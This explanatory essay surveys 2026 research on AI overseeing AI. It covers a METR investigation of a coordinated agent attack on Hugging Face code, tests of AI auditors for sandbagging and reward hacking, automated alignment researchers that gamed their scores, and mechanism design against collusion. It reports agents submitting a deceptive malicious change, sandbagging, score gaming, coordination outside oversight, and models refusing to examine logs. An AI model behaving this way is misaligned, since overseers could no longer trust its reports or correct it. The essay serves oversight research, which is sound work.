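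The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked a second analysis agent, running on the same model, to review the case. Its assessment was even further from the truth. It said that the first agent might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the change.

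METR adds that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the analysis agents. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

### How the investigators checked the analysis

They read many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves. This helped less than it might have, because the analysis agents had usually chosen those parts and could have left out important ones.

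Their best check tested whether their transcripts covered most of the agents involved. They took 100 random messages and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for the exact point where an agent wrote each one. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, and they could find the author of only three of the 15 messages that concerned the attack. They told OpenAI that they might be missing important events, and OpenAI later gave them a much larger set of transcripts.

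In the larger set, the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. If agents outside the set had written 5% of all messages, the chance of drawing a sample with at most one such message would have been less than 4%. This is good evidence even though the agent that did the searching is unreliable, because anyone can confirm a match by opening the transcript at the place the agent cited. The investigators also estimated when each action took place, and OpenAI gave them exact times for 20 actions to test their method.

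So some of the report's claims deserve more trust than others. METR says roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, and a simple text search for the board's name found it in 1,196 transcripts. The claim that about 700 agents joined the attack relies on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of what they did. The claim that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans is weaker still, because the results would look the same if the analysis agents had overlooked or excused such reasoning. METR says these searches can't rule out much clearer examples of it.

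The investigators thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. They also thought that the investigation could not have been done in the time it took without AI.

### Catching every case or counting them

There was no answer key for the Hugging Face transcripts, but *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled for misbehaviour. METR had collected these transcripts from models doing its benchmark tasks and had run a similar test in 2025. Hall and Thompson repeated that test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8.

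Hall and Thompson allowed the auditors to flag 5% of innocent transcripts by mistake. At that rate, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. When they set the auditors to catch more real cases, false alarms rose. They concluded that the models they tested were very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

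If 100 of 10,000 transcripts involve sandbagging, at these rates the auditor would flag 80 of them, along with 495 of the other 9,900. The overseer would have to read 575 transcripts to find 80 real cases, and would still miss 20.

She might only want to know how common sandbagging is, and if she knew both error rates she could work backwards from the number of flags:

(5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 1%

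But this calculation is unreliable when misbehaviour is rare. If the false alarm rate were really 4%, the auditor would flag only 476 transcripts, and the overseer would calculate that less than 0% involved sandbagging. If 20% of the transcripts involved sandbagging, the same mistake would lower her estimate only from 20% to about 19%. So the auditors are better at measuring common misbehaviour than at confirming that serious misbehaviour is very rare, which is what she would most like to know about a reporter.

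The test cases may not resemble what the overseer would meet in practice. Researchers usually produced the sandbagging by telling a model to do it and then removing the instructions from its recorded reasoning. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model is more lenient towards models from its own company. METR's choice of analysis agent makes that question rather pressing. Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to examine the logs.

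### Turning questions into programs

An assessor's answer is easier to trust if it comes with a test that the overseer can run. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to train an AI system that would help people turn a question about another model into a precise test and find data that passes it. The system would do both in a way that people can "justifiably trust".

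His example is the question of when a model sandbags. The oversight system would write a short program that asks one AI system for 20 tasks of a certain kind and gives each task to the model twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once unlabelled. Another AI system scores the answers from 0 to 10. If the unlabelled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average, the model counts as sandbagging on that kind of task. The oversight system then has to find kinds of task on which the model sandbags, and a person can run the program to check whether it was right.

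Transluce would train the system to predict the results of a very large number of such programs. Steinhardt says this training data can never be wrong, because running a program shows its result. This would avoid the problem that Wen and colleagues found with human approval, since training would not reward predictions that merely looked right to a person.

An overseer could use the same approach to test whether her reporter hides faults when it expects nobody to check. The program might give the reporter 20 old releases with known faults, once with a note that a specialist will review its report and once without. If it mentioned 18 of the faults with the note and 9 without, she would have strong evidence that it hides them, and she wouldn't have to trust the system that wrote the program.

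She would still have to trust that the program tests what she meant to ask. For example, the note might make the reporter more careful even if it had hidden nothing before. In the sandbagging example, she would also rely on the AI system that scores the answers. The training data can be wrong about whether a program's output means that a model is sandbagging, though not about what the program outputs. And if the oversight system says that it can't find any kind of task on which the model sandbags, she has no result to confirm and is in the same position as when a critic finds nothing.

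Transluce published this as a plan, so there is no evidence yet of how well such a system would work.

### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems might help find a reliable method for overseeing stronger models if nobody has one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who will one day have to train models more capable than themselves.

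The researchers measured success by the share of the gap between the two models that the training closed. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it could. For instance, if the teacher scored 60% on a test and the strong model could reach 80% at best, a result of 65% would close a quarter of the gap.

Two human researchers spent a week on the best existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They chose their own experiments and shared their findings. When the researchers gave them all the same starting point, they quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, which is another sign that copies of one model add less than you would expect from their number.

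Their best method also worked on tasks it wasn't developed for, scoring 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. The second-best scored 0.75 in maths but made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this doesn't show that such methods can't work on larger models. But an overseer who had seen only the figure of 0.97 would have greatly overestimated how well the method works elsewhere.

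Some copies also raised their scores without solving the problem. In maths, the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so one copy ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In a coding task, another ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, and concluded that people must inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

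In August 2026, Anthropic released a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception. The best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, a more encouraging sign that these ideas can carry over.

Both experiments gave the AI systems a score to improve. Anthropic chose its first problem because it had one objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems lack such a measure. It thinks checking ideas could become harder than producing them. An overseer could then receive hundreds of proposed methods for checking her reporter and need a way to tell which ones work.

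### Rewarding honest reports

All of these proposals would work better if AI systems had a reason to report honestly. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) addresses this with mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that lead people to reveal what they know even when their interests differ from those of whoever sets the rules. In the paper, the person setting the rules doesn't know what an AI system wants or can do.

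They assume that an AI system can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more capable. In a simplified model, they find that this can make testing either very useful or useless. If more capable systems also have aims closer to the designer's, she can do as well as if she already knew each system's abilities and aims. If more capable systems have aims further from hers, testing doesn't help, and she should give every system the same permissions.

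Bergemann and colleagues also consider a weak monitor that chooses how to reward a stronger system. The monitor doesn't know which action is best and may have aims of its own. They construct a set of reward schemes from which even a biased monitor would choose one that leads the stronger system to do what the human wants. But they assume the monitor can see how the stronger system's aims differ from the human's, perhaps by reading its reasoning, and an overseer with such a monitor would already have solved much of her problem.

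With several systems, the designer can reward each one according to what the others report. Suppose that a reporter that has seen a fault expects the assessor to report one 80% of the time, and a reporter that hasn't expects this 10% of the time. The company could treat "there is a fault" as an 80% prediction that the assessor will report one, and "no fault" as a 10% prediction, and penalise the reporter by the Brier score. If the reporter has seen a fault, its average penalties are:

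- for admitting it: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- for hiding it: 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.65

The reporter loses 0.49 points more by hiding the fault than by being honest. If it valued hiding the fault at ten points, the company could make honesty the better choice again by multiplying the penalties by 21. Unlike a bonus for an employee, a larger reward for an AI system need not cost the company anything. Bergemann and colleagues show that if rewards are free and unlimited, and systems of different kinds have different beliefs about each other, a designer can in principle achieve any outcome she wants.

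Bergemann and colleagues present this as a theoretical benchmark, and it depends on knowing in detail what the systems believe about each other. It could also fail if the systems cooperated. If the assessor always said "no fault", a reporter that expected this would get its lowest penalty by saying the same. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to design rules that would exclude every bad outcome of this kind. An overseer has good reason to take the risk of cooperation seriously, because agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to coordinate in the Hugging Face attack.

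The scheme also doesn't help with faults that all the systems missed, because it rewards them for reporting what they noticed. If a reporter and an assessor both thought a two-millisecond test was normal, each would honestly say "no fault" and earn a good score for predicting the other's answer.
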